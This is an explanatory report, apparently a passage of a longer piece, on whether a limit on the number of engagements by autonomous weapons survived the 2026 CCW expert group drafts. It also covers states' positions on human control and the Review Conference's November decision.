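The expert group met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that delegations at the meeting discussed the rolling text and emphasised the need for strong rules to uphold human control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version of the rolling text dated 5 June and a draft final report that the Chair circulated on 7 July. The July draft evidently still mentioned the number of engagements, because delegates later debated removing it.

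The July draft had already lost another safeguard. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), earlier versions had restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wanted this restriction back because other objects can stop being lawful targets before a weapon strikes them. Its example is a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. Without the restriction, each additional engagement is more likely to be a mistake, so limiting the number of engagements matters more. The ICRC also urged states to preserve the "current level of detail" in the measures on human control.

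The expert group's last session began on 31 August. The Chair offered a compromise version of the paragraphs on human control. It kept the scale of the operation, target types, duration and geographical scope but dropped the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, covers the debate on the afternoon of 1 September.

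Norway asked the Chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements. It accepted that "scale of operation" already covered this, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It said that limiting the number of engagements "before some kind of reauthorization is required" was a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what humans had judged and intended before activation. This proposal is very close to a cap on engagements that requires re-authorisation to continue.

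Nigeria called the number a concrete and important safeguard, and warned that deleting it would weaken a carefully balanced package. The ICRC also wanted it restored, and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request that morning. It argued that the number gave useful guidance about what "scale" meant and was not redundant, which suggests that other delegations had said it was.

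Denmark welcomed the deletion without giving a reason. China wanted to cut more, finding the references to scale, duration and geographical scope "quite limiting" and proposing to keep only target types. In China's view, lawful use depends on meeting principles such as distinction, which armed forces can do in different ways in different battles. This is a good objection to one fixed number for every attack, but a weaker one to the December clause, which would have let a commander allow 40 engagements in an empty desert and one beside a town.

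The United States proposed wording that kept scale, duration and geographical scope but did not restore the number of engagements. But it wanted firmer language than the Chair did on limiting a weapon's effects. His draft asked that people "can" limit those effects, while the American delegate argued that they need to limit them as the law requires. The delegate also pointed out that changing the time or place of an attack is sometimes better than shortening it or shrinking its area.

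### Did the number return in the final report?

On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the report and explained the main changes, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not mention restoring the number of engagements. He said part of the paragraph on control measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarification to make it operational. Given the order in which he discussed the paragraph, he was probably referring to the measure on limiting the operation. The 2023 wording of that measure did not include the number of engagements.

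That was not the final version. The Chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, and delegations were still finishing the report the next day. They "stopped the clock" on 4 September so they could adopt the report under that date. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting actually ended in the early hours of 5 September.

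Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some other states for changes that weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not mention the number of engagements, possibly because the reference to it stayed in or because its removal seemed minor compared with the other cuts.

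| Date | Text | Does it name the number of engagements? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ICRC recommendation | No, it refers to "scale of use" |
| 2023 | Expert group's report | No |
| Early 2025 | Rolling text | No, it refers to the "scale of the operation" |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Yes |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Yes, judging by the later debate |
| 1 September 2026 | Chair's compromise version | No |
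| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Probably not |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 | Probably not |

The adopted report most likely omits the number, because the Chair had already removed it and the best-documented late changes made the text less specific. But none of these accounts quotes the adopted clause, and Norway, Nigeria and others had asked for the number to be restored, so it may have been added back late. Only the control measures in the adopted report can confirm whether it was.

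### "Should", "must" or neither?

Under the December text, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through a list of measures that included limiting the number of engagements. By 1 September, the Chair's version introduced the list without "should" or "must". Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Norway thought the list's introduction was clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

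Belgium and Pakistan wanted the wording to be mandatory, although Pakistan was willing to keep the Chair's version if states could not agree on mandatory wording. The ICRC argued that autonomous weapons require all the measures, even if the details vary from case to case. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so making the measures optional as well would leave them almost meaningless.

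Other states read the list as examples. Israel proposed that the measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations, and Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. For these states, a commander might need to limit the number of engagements in one attack but not in another.

The choice of verb was difficult even in paragraphs that had little to do with control. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. This may also explain why he avoided both "should" and "must" when introducing the control measures.

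The best evidence about the verb in the final text on control measures is a statement by Türkiye shortly before adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Its delegate listed paragraphs that used "must", including 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42. The list did not include paragraph 36, which by then seems to have contained the control measures. Türkiye said the list was incomplete, so paragraph 36 may also have used the word. But even if the number of engagements returned to the text, states probably did not agree that they "must" limit it.

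### The dispute over human control

Delegates also argued about whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Israel preferred the second version because the first might suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan replied that calling only the judgement human could suggest that a machine may control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the change because it already considered the original wording a major concession. It was willing to consider the new order if the rest of the package preserved the human role.

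The United States has also been wary of "human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Pakistan, the American delegation proposed in the September talks that people should carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control, including by measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but wanted more than a duty to act with care, arguing that a careful commander might still be using a weapon that nobody could restrain.

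Few of the states that spoke on 1 September wanted constant supervision. Sri Lanka came closest, calling indirect control a loophole and asking for control in real time. States mainly disagreed over Ireland's proposal that people must be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack, although an autonomous weapon might still abort it by itself.

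Norway read the Irish proposal to mean that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. Norway denied that the wording required constant control.

These objections apply much less to a limit on engagements. A weapon can stop after ten engagements without anyone watching it, and a ship's captain could set an air-defence system's limit well above the largest attack expected. States that reject constant supervision could therefore accept a limit as a form of indirect control. The Chair deleted the number, and so removed one of the few measures on the list that would still work after a weapon lost contact with its operator.

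Türkiye said the final text did not create new legal standards for human control or require constant human control. It read every "must" in the text as a reminder of a state's existing obligations. Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it did not accept that these passages reflected customary law binding on everyone. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

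Russia took a similar position on new rules at a preparatory meeting the following week. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia agreed that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide on its form and methods. Under that approach, a Russian commander might limit the number of engagements, but no international rule would require it. According to the American delegate, India's contribution to the 1 September debate concerned ways to abort an attack, not the number of engagements.

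### Which weapons would a limit cover?

The adopted report contains a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening.

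Sari points out that the parts of such a combination may not be fixed. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it, and these roles can change during an attack. A future limit on engagements "per system" would therefore be hard to apply. If the launcher's 40 munitions shared data with each other and with a drone overhead, they might all count as one system, or each munition might form a separate system with the drone. A limit of ten could then mean ten engagements or 400. Counting everything released under one human decision would avoid this ambiguity.

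The definition also leaves out some attacks with many strikes. Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch explained that people must have determined a "specific group of targets" themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it chooses the objects, the definition applies. An attack on a formation that an officer has identified therefore appears to fall outside the definition, however many vehicles the formation contains. A limit that used this definition would have the same gap as one based on the Pentagon's directive, which makes much the same distinction.

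### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Brazil delivered the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the convention, including France, Germany, Norway and Pakistan, and three observer states also joined. They considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Although 70 is a majority, the parties can adopt decisions only by consensus.

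Not all of the 76 states that joined the 2025 statement want to limit the number of engagements. Denmark joined it, but in 2026 welcomed the deletion of the reference to that number. Joining the statement is better evidence that a state supports negotiating an instrument than that it supports any particular clause.

The expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate because it thought another round of discussions would not settle the remaining disputes. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

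The ICRC had asked in August for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. It repeated its appeal for rules during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states not to delay if people are to keep meaningful control over force.

The conference reached its decision on 21 November, a day after Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had expected it to end. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that experts would have two years to draw up international rules. They must do so by consensus, and states have not decided whether the resulting instrument will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the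 lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from these two countries.

The decision requires the experts to produce an instrument, not just discuss one. This was more than Russia had wanted in September but less than Austria and the ICRC had wanted. The decision did not settle whether the instrument will mention the number of engagements.

### What this means for a limit on engagements

States could restore the words during the next two years, but any state can block them. China considered even the reference to scale too limiting, and Denmark's position shows that some states that favour negotiations may also object. Norway's argument may be the most useful to supporters. If "scale of operation" already covers the number of engagements, naming that number would clarify the text without adding a restriction. But a state that agrees with Norway about the meaning of "scale" may see no need for the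 extra words.

A less ambitious option would be to leave the text unchanged and record what "scale" means. In den Bosch did something similar on 4 September, when he read out the group's understanding of a "specific group of targets" without changing the definition. A future chair could state that the scale of an operation includes the number of engagements. Military lawyers could cite that statement, though it would carry less weight than the text itself.

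The expert group's report is agreed text rather than a treaty, so even a clear clause in it would not bind anyone. A political declaration would not be legally binding either, although it could put pressure on the states that endorsed it. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, as the convention's existing protocols do. If it said that states "should" limit engagements, the limit would be a recommendation even though the protocol was binding.

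The existing duties on attacks remain binding whether or not states adopt the clause. States can also act without waiting for an agreement. Norway, for example, could write its own proposal into its rules of engagement and require a new human decision after a set number of engagements.
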